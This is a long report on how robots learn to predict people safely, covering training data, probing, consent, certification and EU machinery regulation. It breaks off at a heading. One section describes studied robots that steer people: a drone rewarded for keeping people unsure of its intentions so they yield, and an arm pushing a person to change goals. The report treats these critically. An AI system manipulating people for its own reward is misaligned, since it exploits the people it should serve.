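A robot that can learn about people without exploring doesn't have to trade safety against learning, and there is a strong case for trying this first. Exploring doesn't help a robot learn how people would move whatever it did, which is much of what a human model covers. Other sources also offer far more data than a robot could collect by reaching into a bin. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, its app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years of human activity per day, and nobody has to stand next to a robot to produce it.

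### Recordings of people

Figure reported in September 2026 that training on this footage had helped its robots complete household tasks. Its engineers trained two versions of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its humanoid, on the same examples of three tasks. One version had first trained on Index, the collection of human videos, while the other started from random values. The robots then tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes around San Francisco where Figure had never collected data. The version trained on Index completed 56% of its trials and the other 9%, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). Alexander Levi, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, reports the 56% as 237 of 420 attempts.

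To pass the test, the robot had to finish the whole task without anyone intervening for safety. In one task, for example, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, taking no more than a minute for each. The pretraining was the only difference between the two versions, so the result is good evidence that recordings of people can teach a robot household skills.

The success rate is not evidence that the robot can predict a bystander, because it counts a crooked duvet and a person stepping in to prevent an accident alike as failures. Figure also found that the error in predicting actions fell steadily with every doubling of the Index data, over an eightfold range. More footage would probably also improve a human model's estimates of how fast people reach or where they walk next, but footage without robots can't teach the model how people react to them.

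Some of the footage may come closer. Figure lets people book one of its contributors to help with chores, so a few videos could show residents working around a stranger in their kitchen. A robot could learn from these videos how people make room for a human helper, but not whether they would do the same for a humanoid.

Even for skills, human recordings may not be enough by themselves. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, found that its models represented human and robot data very differently when they had little or no pretraining on robot data, but much more similarly after pretraining on a large and varied set of it.

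### Training beside a replayed person

Engineers can also let a robot practise in a simulator with virtual people who replay recorded human movements. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) does this in a benchmark of eight collaborative tasks, including handing over objects and lifting something together. Each task comes with 8 to 15 motion-capture recordings, and the robot trains with the SARA shield active.

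A recording of a person plays at the same pace however slow the robot is, which is a problem in a handover. In an earlier benchmark, the simulated hand held out an object and then froze. Human-Robot Gym instead plays the recording slightly forwards and backwards at varying speeds until the robot has done its part, so the person seems to fidget. But the simulated person keeps waiting however long the robot takes, and doesn't pull back if the gripper arrives too fast.

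To test how well the training transfers to new movements, Thumm and colleagues trained robots on seven of the nine recordings for the lifting task and tested them on the other two, then repeated this with different splits. The robots did only slightly worse on the new recordings, which is encouraging given how few they had trained on. The group had already used a robot trained this way in real collaborative work.

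The people in the held-out recordings also ignored the robot completely, so the test covered new movements but not new reactions. Tasks that depended more on the person were also much harder. The best robots succeeded almost every time at picking and placing objects near a person, but none of the methods learned to take an object from a person's hand or to stack objects with a person. The latter two tasks also require more dexterity, so human behaviour is only part of the explanation.

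### Remotely operated robots

Remote operation produces recordings of people with a real robot in the room. Tau's cleaning pilot works this way. Market Business News reports that 1X, which is taking orders for its NEO home robot, will let owners schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Such recordings can show how residents step around a robot, whether they talk to it, and how close they let it come. Chen and colleagues built their driver models in a similar way.

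But a careful operator prevents the encounters that the robot most needs to learn from. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that safety lags behind in the large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, partly because good data on failures and near misses in physical contact are scarce.

The missing encounters also bias the recordings that remain. Suppose half the residents who approach a robot are attentive and half are distracted. Like the workers at the bin, the attentive ones give way 90% of the time and the distracted ones 30%, so 60% would give way overall. Now suppose the operator stops the robot in 80% of encounters with distracted residents but only 20% of those with attentive ones. Four in five of the remaining encounters then involve someone attentive, and people give way in 78% of the recordings. More recordings collected this way would reduce the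 uncertainty around the 78% estimate but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%.

An engineer can reduce the bias by keeping the moments when the operator stepped in and marking their outcomes as unknown. The robot could then identify situations where it lacks data, though the data still wouldn't include what the resident would have done without the intervention.

### Simulated people who react

In a simulator, near misses endanger no one, and a simulated person can respond to the robot. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) used simulation to teach a robot to help someone stand up from a chair and to lift and carry someone, both of which would be risky to learn on patients.

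They first trained the simulated patient by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for moving like the people in a small set of motion recordings, twelve for each task from six participants. In the recordings of the standing task, a second person played the robot by holding out two sticks as its arms. A hidden setting, drawn at random for each attempt, varied the simulated patient's timing and posture, which tripled the variation in its joint angles. Without the recordings, the simulated patient earned reward with postures that looked nothing like a person standing up.

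The robot then learned from successful simulated attempts, 957 for standing and 589 for lifting. In new simulated trials, it completed the standing task 95.7% of the time and the lifting task 74.0%. Practising with patients of different strengths helped. A robot trained only with full-strength patients completed the standing task 90.3% of the time.

On a real manikin, however, the robot's arms moved up towards the armpits but did not reliably reach high enough to help anyone stand. Ban and colleagues then added five real demonstrations, collected with a person in the chair and an operator supervising the robot. These lasted 6 minutes and 26 seconds in total, which is very little real data for such a physical task. After this extra training, the robot assisted one able-bodied participant at reduced speed, with an operator ready to stop it. But an able-bodied person can stand without help,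 so the trial can't show whether the robot would support a patient who can't.

The bigger limitation is that the simulated patient learned to cooperate. Its reward included points for touching the robot's arms in the standing task, and for reaching the robot's handle and footrests in the lifting task, so it will never panic, change its mind or grab the robot's wrist. The researchers did not intend it to model how people recover when a robot does something strange, and they kept only successful attempts for training. They suggest that a lack of examples of recovery from early mistakes may explain some of the robot's failures.

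Researchers could program a simulated patient who panics, but they would have to decide how often and in what way. The robot would learn those assumptions, and doing well in the simulator wouldn't show whether they were right. In the on-screen diamond game, the robot that did best with simulated people did not do best with real ones.

### Asking people

A robot can learn some things more easily by asking people than by testing them. *PrioriTouch* is a system for robots that wash or dress people, where the robot's whole arm may press on several parts of the body at once. If the robot eases off the stomach while reaching across to wipe an arm, it may press harder on the shoulder. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) wanted the system to learn each person's preferences without trial and error on that person's body, which they consider risky and inefficient.

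The robot starts from a survey. The researchers showed 98 adults, about half of whom reported a disability, a sketch of a soft home-helper robot and asked where they would accept its touch. They set the first force limit for each part of the body as follows:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × (times people chose this part ÷ times they chose the most popular part)

If a part of the body has a pain limit of 100 newtons and people chose it half as often as the most popular part, its comfort limit is 35 newtons. How often people chose a part measures their willingness to be touched there rather than their tolerance of force, so it is a rough guide, but it can only lower the limit.

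When the person says something feels wrong, such as "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot interprets it as a request for slightly less force on that part of the body. It then moves its arm away and sets up a *digital twin*, a simulation of itself and the person in their current positions. The simulation shows how relieving one part of the body affects the others, so the robot uses it to try different priorities among the points of contact until it finds an order that respects the new limits. It touches the person again only after finding that order.

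The pauses for simulation averaged 52 seconds at first and fell to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved. Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system in a bed-bathing task, and seven preferred it to a method that reordered its priorities by a fixed rule. They rated the two similarly for comfort (4.82 against 4.65 out of 5), so the preference may have more to do with how well the robot cleaned, where the gap was wider (3.06 against 2.53). When the researchers made the digital twin's body shapes less accurate, the robot needed only 12% more feedback.

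The wording of the feedback also matters. In a separate study, 11 people either described how a contact felt or stated a change in force in newtons. Ten preferred describing it and found this less demanding and less irritating, though descriptions are less precise.

Madan and colleagues don't think questions can replace contact entirely. What people say they would accept can differ from what feels comfortable, and comfort also depends on posture, clothing and tiredness. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, by Park and Collins (2026), deals with assistive devices such as exoskeletons, whose users can't compare a setting with the previous one until they have tried it. At an assumed two minutes per trial, 200 comparisons would take 400 minutes. Their method learns to predict how each setting will affect the person, so that it can choose more useful trials and pick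 the final setting without another trial. They have tested it only on simulated users.

#### A question or a reach?

Researchers don't seem to have compared spoken questions with physical probes on the same people, but the bin example allows a rough comparison. Suppose the robot asks the worker, "Are you keeping an eye on my arm?", and both attentive and distracted workers answer correctly 80% of the time. If the robot initially considers the worker equally likely to be attentive or distracted, the answer has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. That is almost as much as the 0.30 bits from a full reach, and asking doesn't risk a collision.

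Repeating the question adds little, though, because a worker who wrongly believes they are paying attention will probably give the same answer. Repeated reaches can reveal more, especially if they are spread over a shift. A distracted worker is also likely to look up when the robot speaks, which spoils the measurement of their attention but makes the next few seconds safer.

| | Spoken question | Physical probe |
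|---|---|---|
| Cost to the person | An interruption and some mental effort | A risk of contact, which depends on speed and distance |
| Time | Seconds for an answer, plus 30 to 52 seconds of simulation in PrioriTouch | About half a second for a half-metre reach at 1 m/s, but two minutes per exoskeleton trial |
| More reliable for | Plans, preferences and pain | Reflexes and habits the person isn't aware of |
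| Main source of error | The person guesses or is too polite to complain | One reaction may not be typical |

To learn many facts, such as which compartment a worker needs next, a robot should simply ask or watch. But the worker can only guess whether they will jerk a hand forward when the robot's arm moves faster.

### What only a live encounter can teach

Reflexes are the clearest example of something a robot can't fully learn from other people's data. That data can give the robot only a starting point, because how someone reacts at close range, before they have had time to think, depends on both the particular person and the particular robot.

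A good starting point reduces the amount of testing a robot needs, but some testing is still necessary. In the earlier bin calculation, the robot needed about four near probes to become 95% sure that a worker was attentive. Asking one question with 80% reliable answers would reduce that to about three on average. Pooled recordings might reduce it further if they include workers with a robot.

Some of the live encounters can also be ordinary work instead of probes. If the arm moves slowly enough that contact would be harmless, it can record the reactions it causes as it works. It can learn how comfortable people are with real pressure in the same way, as in PrioriTouch, where the person comments while the robot does its job. The robot needs to go beyond its usual work only to learn how people react to faster or closer movement.

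One visit won't be enough, however, because people adapt. Park and Collins cite research in which people took about 330 minutes to get used to an exoskeleton. A worker's reactions to a robot arm at the bin may also be different after a week, and on the first day the robot has no recording of that worker from which to learn how they will change.

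## How do people respond to being tested, and what say do they have?

Workers also learn about the robot while it is learning about them. After a week beside an arm that always stops for them, they may no longer bother to look up. Most of the methods so far assume that a person's hidden trait stays the same while the robot measures it, so the robot can become very sure of an estimate that is no longer true.

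### When the trait changes

Suppose the worker at the bin starts the shift attentive and gives way eight times in a row, then loses concentration and carries on at every later reach. As before, attentive workers give way 90% of the time and distracted workers 30%. The table compares a robot that assumes the worker's attentiveness is fixed with one that allows a 5% chance that the worker switches between attentive and distracted from one reach to the next.

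| What the robot has seen | Belief in "attentive", trait assumed fixed | Belief in "attentive", trait may change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way eight times | 99.98% | 97% |
| Then carries on once | 99.9% | 64% |
| Carries on twice | 99.3% | 20% |
| Carries on three times | 95% | 4% |
| Carries on four times | 73% | 1% |
| Carries on five times | 28% | 1% |

The robot that assumes a fixed trait needs five close calls before it rates the worker as more likely distracted than attentive, while the robot that allows for change needs two. Extra data makes the fixed assumption more dangerous. If the worker had given way 20 times first, the robot with that assumption would need 12 close calls, and the other would still need only two. The drawback of allowing for change is that the robot is sometimes needlessly cautious, because even an attentive worker carries on instead of giving way one time in ten.

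The 5% figure applies if the change is random, but the robot may cause it. Suppose an attentive worker has a 10% chance of becoming careless each time the arm stops for them. After seven stops, the chance that they are still attentive is 0.9⁷, or 48%. A safety filter that always yields could therefore make workers careless. Sadigh and colleagues also mention that a defensive driver may become more aggressive when a car tests them. To predict either effect, the robot needs a human model in which the chance of switching depends on what the robot does.

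### How quickly people catch on

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, measured how people's reactions to an autonomous car changed over repeated encounters. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver, for example by merging in front of them. It was built on the assumption that people would respond the same way every time. In the online version, 45 people chose whether to yield or pass, and another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

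The autonomous car slowed people down at first. By the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had already rarely yielded. The people in the simulator also got significantly further along the road, and the change was large, averaging about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. These drivers had practised without the autonomous car until they scored at expert level, so they had probably learned about the car rather than just become better drivers.

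The evidence that people exploit a cautious robot is weaker. In another experiment, 11 people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One version of the drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance. Sagheb and colleagues noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got used to this drone. But the average time the drone spent backing off did not rise significantly between the first eight crossings and the last eight.

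### How long a robot needs to be sure

A robot that relies on its belief about a person should know how long that belief could take to become accurate. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate this. In this method, the robot's model adapts while the person's goal stays the same.

This analysis treats the robot's belief about a person's goal as something the person controls by moving. To find the worst-case time to learn the goal, a computer searches for the movements that would keep the robot unsure for longest, using only movements that are reasonably likely for someone with that goal. Searching for the most revealing movements instead gives the best-case time.

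In one simulation, an autonomous car plans to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, who may go straight or turn. The car guards against both possibilities for a while and then commits to a plan for the more likely one. Bajcsy and colleagues compared three ways to choose when to commit. In the table, a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

| When the car commits | Starting belief | Average distance left to its goal | Average closest gap |
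|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 s, a rule of thumb | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 s, a rule of thumb | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the worst-case time to learn | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| After the worst-case time to learn | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Waiting for the worst-case time let the car make more progress than constant caution did, and the average gap was nearly as large. But the gaps varied a lot between runs, so a positive average doesn't mean every run was safe. The calculation also gives no protection if the driver changes their mind after the car has committed.

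Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated how soon a robot could notice that its model of a walking person was wrong. In a simulated bookstore, a robot that started undecided needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds to become 90% sure, even if the person moved in the most revealing way. A robot that started confident in its model took longer. The undecided robot needed longest when the person was in a cramped corner, where every available step could fit the model. A robot could be slow to notice a change at a crowded bin for the same reason, since the worker has few ways to move.

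### Modelling a person who learns

Several researchers have gone further and put the person's learning into the human model. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe what a person currently believes about a robot with a set of numbers θ, which change with experience:

θ′ = f(θ, what the person did and saw)

A neural network learned to approximate f from recordings of 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm drifted to one side, which they had to learn to correct. With this model, the robot could plan how to teach them. It exaggerated the drift at the start so that people noticed it sooner.

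Ten other people then tried the arm with and without this teaching, for about three minutes each. Their commands were significantly closer to ideal with the teaching, but in questionnaires they reported no improvement in how well they controlled or understood the arm.

For repeated encounters, Sagheb and colleagues use two hidden quantities:

z′ = g(situation, both sides' actions, z, φ)

φ′ = h(situation, both sides' actions, φ)

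At the bin, z could be whether the worker is currently giving way, and φ could be how the worker's habits change in response to the arm. If the arm stops every time, z might remain "gives way" for a few days while φ shifts towards "will stop giving way soon". A robot that tracks only z would not detect this shift until the worker's behaviour changed. Planning with both quantities takes a lot of computation, and the experiments involved one person at a time.

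### When learning turns into steering

A robot that can predict how its actions will change a person can also choose the changes that serve its own goals. In a highway simulation by Wang and colleagues, a car probes the driver behind it to estimate how fast they want to go. If the estimate is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car slows down and blocks the driver until they move to the faster lane. The simulated driver benefited by ending up 20% faster, but the car never found out whether they wanted to change lanes.

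A robot can also steer people when its objective doesn't call for it. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person guides a robot arm towards one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. The robot's objective was to complete the task with little intervention, not to change the person's mind. But because its model allowed for people changing their goals, the robot pushed hard early on to change the person's mind, which left it less to do later. This helps if the robot is right about which tray has room, but a mistaken robot will persuade the person to make the same mistake.

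#### Influence with a way out

Pandya and colleagues designed SLIDE, the policy for two arms reaching for mugs and bottles, to influence people only when the robot has a safe way to back out. Like the Deception Game planner, it plans against an imaginary opponent who may make any movement the robot predicts is likely enough. The robot can head for a bottle to get the person to switch to a mug only if it could still avoid a collision if the person doesn't switch. In one run with a simulated person who never changed goals, the robot first tried to get them to switch, then took a different object.

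The predictions helped by ruling out many movements. Of the 20 units that each joint in the person's arm could physically move through, SLIDE had to guard against about 8 on average, compared with about 12.5 for a version that ignored people's reactions to the robot. SLIDE gained most of its freedom when little was happening between the two arms. Around the moments when the person was changing their mind, the two figures were almost the same, at about 13 and 14.

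In these simulations, each encounter started afresh. A real person who kept losing the bottle might learn to grab it first. They would then act like the simulated person who always went for the robot's apparent target, and SLIDE's collision rate doubled with that simulated person.

#### Whose interests count

A safe way out prevents collisions, but it doesn't limit what the robot may steer people towards. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as robot behaviour that changes what the person does and increases the robot's reward. The person's interests matter under this definition only if an engineer includes them in the reward.

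Their second drone shows what can happen otherwise. It maximised:

its own reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about what it wants

This reverses the information bonus of a probing robot, since the drone gets more reward for keeping the *person* uncertain. It switched at random between backing off early and late. People could no longer tell when it would yield, so they let it go first more often, and it spent significantly less time backing off than the predictable drone.

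One way to judge such methods is to ask whether they would still work if the person understood them. A car that edges forward passes this test, because the other driver knows exactly what it is doing. The second drone fails, because its method depends on people being unable to predict what it will do.

Regulators have started to address a related kind of steering. According to Mediafax's *China vrea să împiedice oamenii să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi*, guidelines from China's science ministry advise developers not to judge a companion robot by how long people spend with it or how attached they become to it.

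### Feeling safe and being safe

How safe people feel near a robot does not always match how dangerous it is. An arm that stays below the force limits may still alarm a worker when it appears beside their elbow, while another worker may be relaxed next to an arm with worn brakes. Researchers usually measure felt safety with questionnaires or signs of stress such as heart rate, but very few seem to have done so with robots that probe people at close range. Ji and colleagues asked participants about unacceptable behaviour, but represented the robot as a dot on a screen.

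The closest evidence is about predictability. Sagheb and colleagues had 20 people drive alongside three versions of an autonomous car, 60 times each, and rate each version from 1 to 7. The version that planned for how drivers would adapt slowed them down throughout the experiment, while the other two lost their effect. Drivers found this version significantly harder to predict and said they had to change their own driving more. After allowing for differences between drivers, the differences between the cars explained about 37% of the variation in the predictability ratings, a large effect.

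At the intersection, the car rated least predictable had the fewest collisions. On the highway, it had about as many as a version that added random noise to its movements. Predictability ratings are therefore a poor substitute for collision counts, and a low collision count doesn't show that people are comfortable.

How safe people feel can still affect their physical safety. A startled worker may jerk a hand into the robot arm's path, and one who feels too safe may stop watching. Engineers should therefore want people to judge the danger accurately rather than feel as safe as possible. Questionnaires alone can't show whether people do, since participants in Tian and colleagues' study changed how they used the arm without noticing any improvement.

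People's first impressions of a robot may not last, either. Sagheb and colleagues cite research in which trust in robots broke down over repeated encounters. They also demonstrated their drone to participants beforehand, because people may hesitate to walk near one, but a passer-by does not get a demonstration.

### Who has agreed to be tested?

The participants in the drone study gave written consent under their university's rules, and people in such studies can normally leave whenever they like. A pedestrian in front of a probing car hasn't agreed to be tested and probably doesn't know it's happening. A visitor to a home with a robot is in the same position, even if the owner has signed the robot company's terms. A factory worker may have signed a form, but may have worried about losing their job if they refused.

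Many people would say that no consent is necessary, because probing is ordinary social behaviour. Drivers edge into an intersection to see who will let them through, and pedestrians put a foot on the road to see whether a car slows down. Traffic would barely move if everyone had to ask first, and a robot that couldn't probe might wait at a busy intersection indefinitely. People can also ignore the probing, as drivers learned to do with Sagheb and colleagues' car.

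The argument that probing is experimentation rests on how often robots would do it and what happens to the results. A human driver who probes another at an intersection wants to get through and soon forgets the reaction, whereas a company can store the reactions its robots provoke, combine millions of them and use them to improve every robot it sells. The people tested bear some of the risk and may not benefit.

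Small risks also add up across a fleet. If 1,000 cars each probed 20 drivers a day, they would make 7.3 million probes a year. If one in a million ended in a collision, there would be about seven collisions. When an empty car edges forward, only people outside it can get hurt, whereas a human driver doing the same would share the danger.

Much of this disagreement depends on why the robot moves. If a car has to merge and edges over no more boldly than a considerate driver would, it seems to need no special permission. But if it edges over only to collect data, or takes a greater risk than the merge requires, it is experimenting on the other driver. Implicit dual control is therefore closer to ordinary driving than a bonus for information, which can reward probes that don't help with the task. An engineer who keeps the bonus should use it only around people who have agreed to be tested.

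Consent at the bin could be fairly simple. The factory could tell workers that the arm sometimes moves to check whether they are watching, and give each of them a switch that turns this off. The factory shouldn't announce each probe, because even a distracted worker would then look up. For a worker who opts out, the arm would use the worst-case filter and wait until the bin is clear. The factory would lose some output and would have to make sure the worker isn't penalised for that.

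Nobody can offer such a switch to everyone on a street, so a robot there has to be limited to the movements its task requires.

### Recordings made at home

Consent is an issue even when a household robot doesn't probe anyone, because it records whoever is in the room. Tau's terms let anyone present stop a cleaning visit, but a guest who arrives halfway through won't have read them. Children can't give meaningful consent to being recorded.

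On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the standard would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and encrypted storage of biometric data. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and permanently erase everything on a robot when it is scrapped. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

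None of this is in force. The proposal is open for comment until 9 December, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026). The ministry plans nine standards and allows 18 months to develop each, as 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports.

The reported rules cover data and intimate contact, but not a robot that moves closer to see how someone reacts. They also don't specify whose consent a company would need when several people share a room. Deleting a video doesn't remove what a model of human behavior has already learned from it. A company could avoid part of this problem by storing only the positions and speeds of people's hands and bodies, which are often enough to predict a reaching movement and reveal much less about a guest than video does.

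## What would show that a learning robot is safe enough, and what do the rules require?

Workers asked to let a robot arm test them might reasonably want to know how likely it is to injure them. A record of tests without injuries only partly answers that question, and it is weaker evidence if the robot keeps changing after the tests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing dangerously in each trial. The chance that n independent trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, an engineer can rule out with 95% confidence any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. For large n, the highest value that remains is

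p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is ln 20, rounded up. The Deception Game planner had no failures in a thousand simulated runs of the small road crossing, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If the arm at the parts bin met the worker's hand once a minute, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean one or two failures per eight-hour shift.

The rule also applies to hours of operation. To show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without one. Running non-stop, one robot would take 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The robot also has to be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and one that is ten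 times safer has a 74% chance.

Factories already use targets of this size. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, ISO 10218-2 sets "PL d or SIL 2" as the default reliability for a protective stop and for the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed. Both grades mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and chips, and from how well the system detects its own faults, instead of testing for 3 million hours. A neural network can't be assessed that way, because its failures depend on the inputs it receives, and there is no standard data on how often it will meet one it handles badly.

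Ordinary reliability is far easier to demonstrate than a low rate of serious injuries. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which still leaves 100 mistakes a day. To show that the robot makes fewer than one mistake a day, its maker would need 30,000 movements without a mistake, which takes three days. So a company can quickly learn whether its robot is good at its job and still know very little about how often the robot will seriously hurt someone.

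All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 clean reaches, 100 with each of ten workers. If one worker in 20 tends to jerk a hand towards the arm, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does. To be 95% confident that fewer than one worker in 20 reacts this way, the engineer has to test about 60 different people and see none of them do it, however many reaches each person sits through. The problem is worse in simulation, where a million runs may all use the same equations for the person.

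### When the tested robot is no longer the one in use

Evidence that one version of a learning robot is safe doesn't show that the next version is. Suppose a company has 1,000 identical robots, each working eight hours a day near people, and none of them ever fails. The table shows what the company can claim about the current version if it counts only that version's hours.

| How often the software changes | Hours on one version | Highest failure rate still possible |
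|---|---|---|
| Every day | 8,000 | 1 per 2,700 hours |
| Every week | 56,000 | 1 per 19,000 hours |
| Every year | 2.9 million | 1 per 970,000 hours |

If each robot learns separately from its own worker, there are 1,000 versions, and each has only its own hours behind it.

Ignoring all evidence from earlier versions is too strict if an update changes very little. The company could test each new version on recordings of past encounters, which would catch repeats of earlier mistakes. But a recorded worker can't react to a movement that the old version never made. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method of changing the robot's plan in small steps is a more rigorous way to reuse earlier evidence, but it requires knowing how strongly people respond to each change.

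### Certifying the part that stays the same

The usual approach is to certify a safety filter that checks the learning part's commands, then freeze the filter while the learning part keeps changing. Every hour of use then counts as evidence about the same filter. If the filter's proof covers every command the learning part could send, updating the learning part doesn't require a new proof.

A filter is also quicker to test than a whole robot. If the learning part generates a dangerous command once an hour and the filter fails to stop one in a million of them, a dangerous command gets through once per million hours. An engineer needs to test the filter on 3 million dangerous commands to confirm its failure rate, which takes about 83 hours on a test rig that sends ten a second. This tests only the software, so the brakes need separate tests.

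The calculation assumes that the learning part proposes dangerous movements without regard to the filter's weaknesses. This may not be true of a robot trained by reinforcement learning. If the filter wrongly permits a fast movement that finishes the job sooner, the robot earns more reward for that movement and will use it more often. The test commands should therefore include commands from a program trained to get past the filter.

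**Perception** is the largest part such a certificate can leave out. Suppose the camera system misses a hand in one of every 10,000 approaches, and the worker reaches towards the bin 60 times an hour. The system then misses a hand about once every 167 hours. Not every miss leads to contact, but misses would be 6,000 times as frequent as the failures the filter's certificate allows.

If the filter uses learned predictions to decide how close the arm may come to a person, an update to the human model also changes the filter, and the certificate no longer covers what is running. The maker can freeze the predictor along with the filter, or let the learning part choose only among settings that are all safe, as Borquez and Fisac did with their racing car.

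### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) contains something close to this arrangement. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the text explicitly includes the machine's "learning phase". For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy, it adds three conditions:

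- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

These rules allow a robot to keep learning while in use, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover in advance the hazards that could foreseeably arise from the way the machine is meant to evolve. If a filter shrinks its margin from 36 cm to 12 cm as its predictions improve, the manufacturer would apparently have to show at the start that every margin in that range is safe, including a 12 cm margin that the robot has adopted by mistake. An arm that probes by edging towards the bin to see whether the worker notices stays inside its movement space, but the manufacturer would be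 wise to list such movements as part of the arm's defined task.

The regulation covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines by "readily predictable human behaviour". It doesn't require protection against every possible human movement, but the manufacturer does need at least a written model of how people will behave around the machine. For example, it seems readily predictable that a worker will stop looking up if the arm always stops. The manufacturer must also protect people from contact and from the psychological stress of working with the machine, in ways that suit whether they only share its space or interact with it.

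#### Who checks the learning part

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. An outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and any such system built into a machine. Manufacturers can do their own assessment of ordinary person detectors and the logic units that run safety functions if they follow a suitable official standard. A manufacturer could therefore assess a fixed filter with a light curtain this way, but would need an outside body to assess a filter that learns from experience.

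It is less clear whether "self-evolving behaviour" includes the behaviour of a neural network that was trained once and then frozen. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and reads it as covering frozen networks because their behaviour came from learning. The regulation's introductory notes exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. Intertek's reading is safer for people near the robot, since a frozen person detector can miss somebody just as easily as one that is still learning.

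Anyone who later changes a machine, such as its owner or supplier, has to carry out a new assessment if the manufacturer didn't plan the change and it adds enough risk to require significant new protection. This would probably apply to the manager who loosened the rule at the bin after a cautious first month, if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen the looser rule.

#### Dates and amendments

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Machines already sold under the directive can stay on the market. The machine-tool association CECIMO published a joint industry position, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (January 2026). According to IBF Solutions, industry wanted to postpone two requirements until 11 December 2027. One is a log of the safety software versions installed, kept for five years after each upload. An investigator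 would need that log to find out which version a learning robot was running when it hurt someone.

A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed how the European Union's machinery law fits with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but it did not delay the start date. Machines with "high-risk" AI would have had to meet both laws in full. Now the European Commission has to write the relevant AI Act requirements into the machinery rules, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, under the new wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, cautions in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It adds that official standards on AI under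 the machinery rules don't exist yet, although the basic safety requirements apply without them.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a machine faster or more convenient does not perform a safety function. A model of nearby humans that sets the filter's margin would therefore count, but one that only chooses when the robot reaches probably would not, as long as a separate limit makes a wrong prediction harmless.

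Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules, so its government had to assess the change. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports the UK government's view that relatively few machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present. To meet it, a machine must use AI as a safety component and belong to a category subject to outside assessment, including categories where following a standard removes the need for that assessment. A factory arm with a learned person detector seems to meet both conditions.

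Home robots may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes household appliances, such as washing machines, that are covered by other EU laws. It isn't obvious whether a humanoid that vacuums is such an appliance. If the regulation does apply, the manufacturer has to allow for consumers knowing less about machinery than professionals do. That duty extends to machines normally used to provide a service to consumers, so a robot cleaning service in Europe could not assume that its customers understand the robot.

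### What the robot standards cover

Laws like this set goals, and technical standards give engineers detailed ways to meet them. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but in the EU, a product that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

#### Industrial arms

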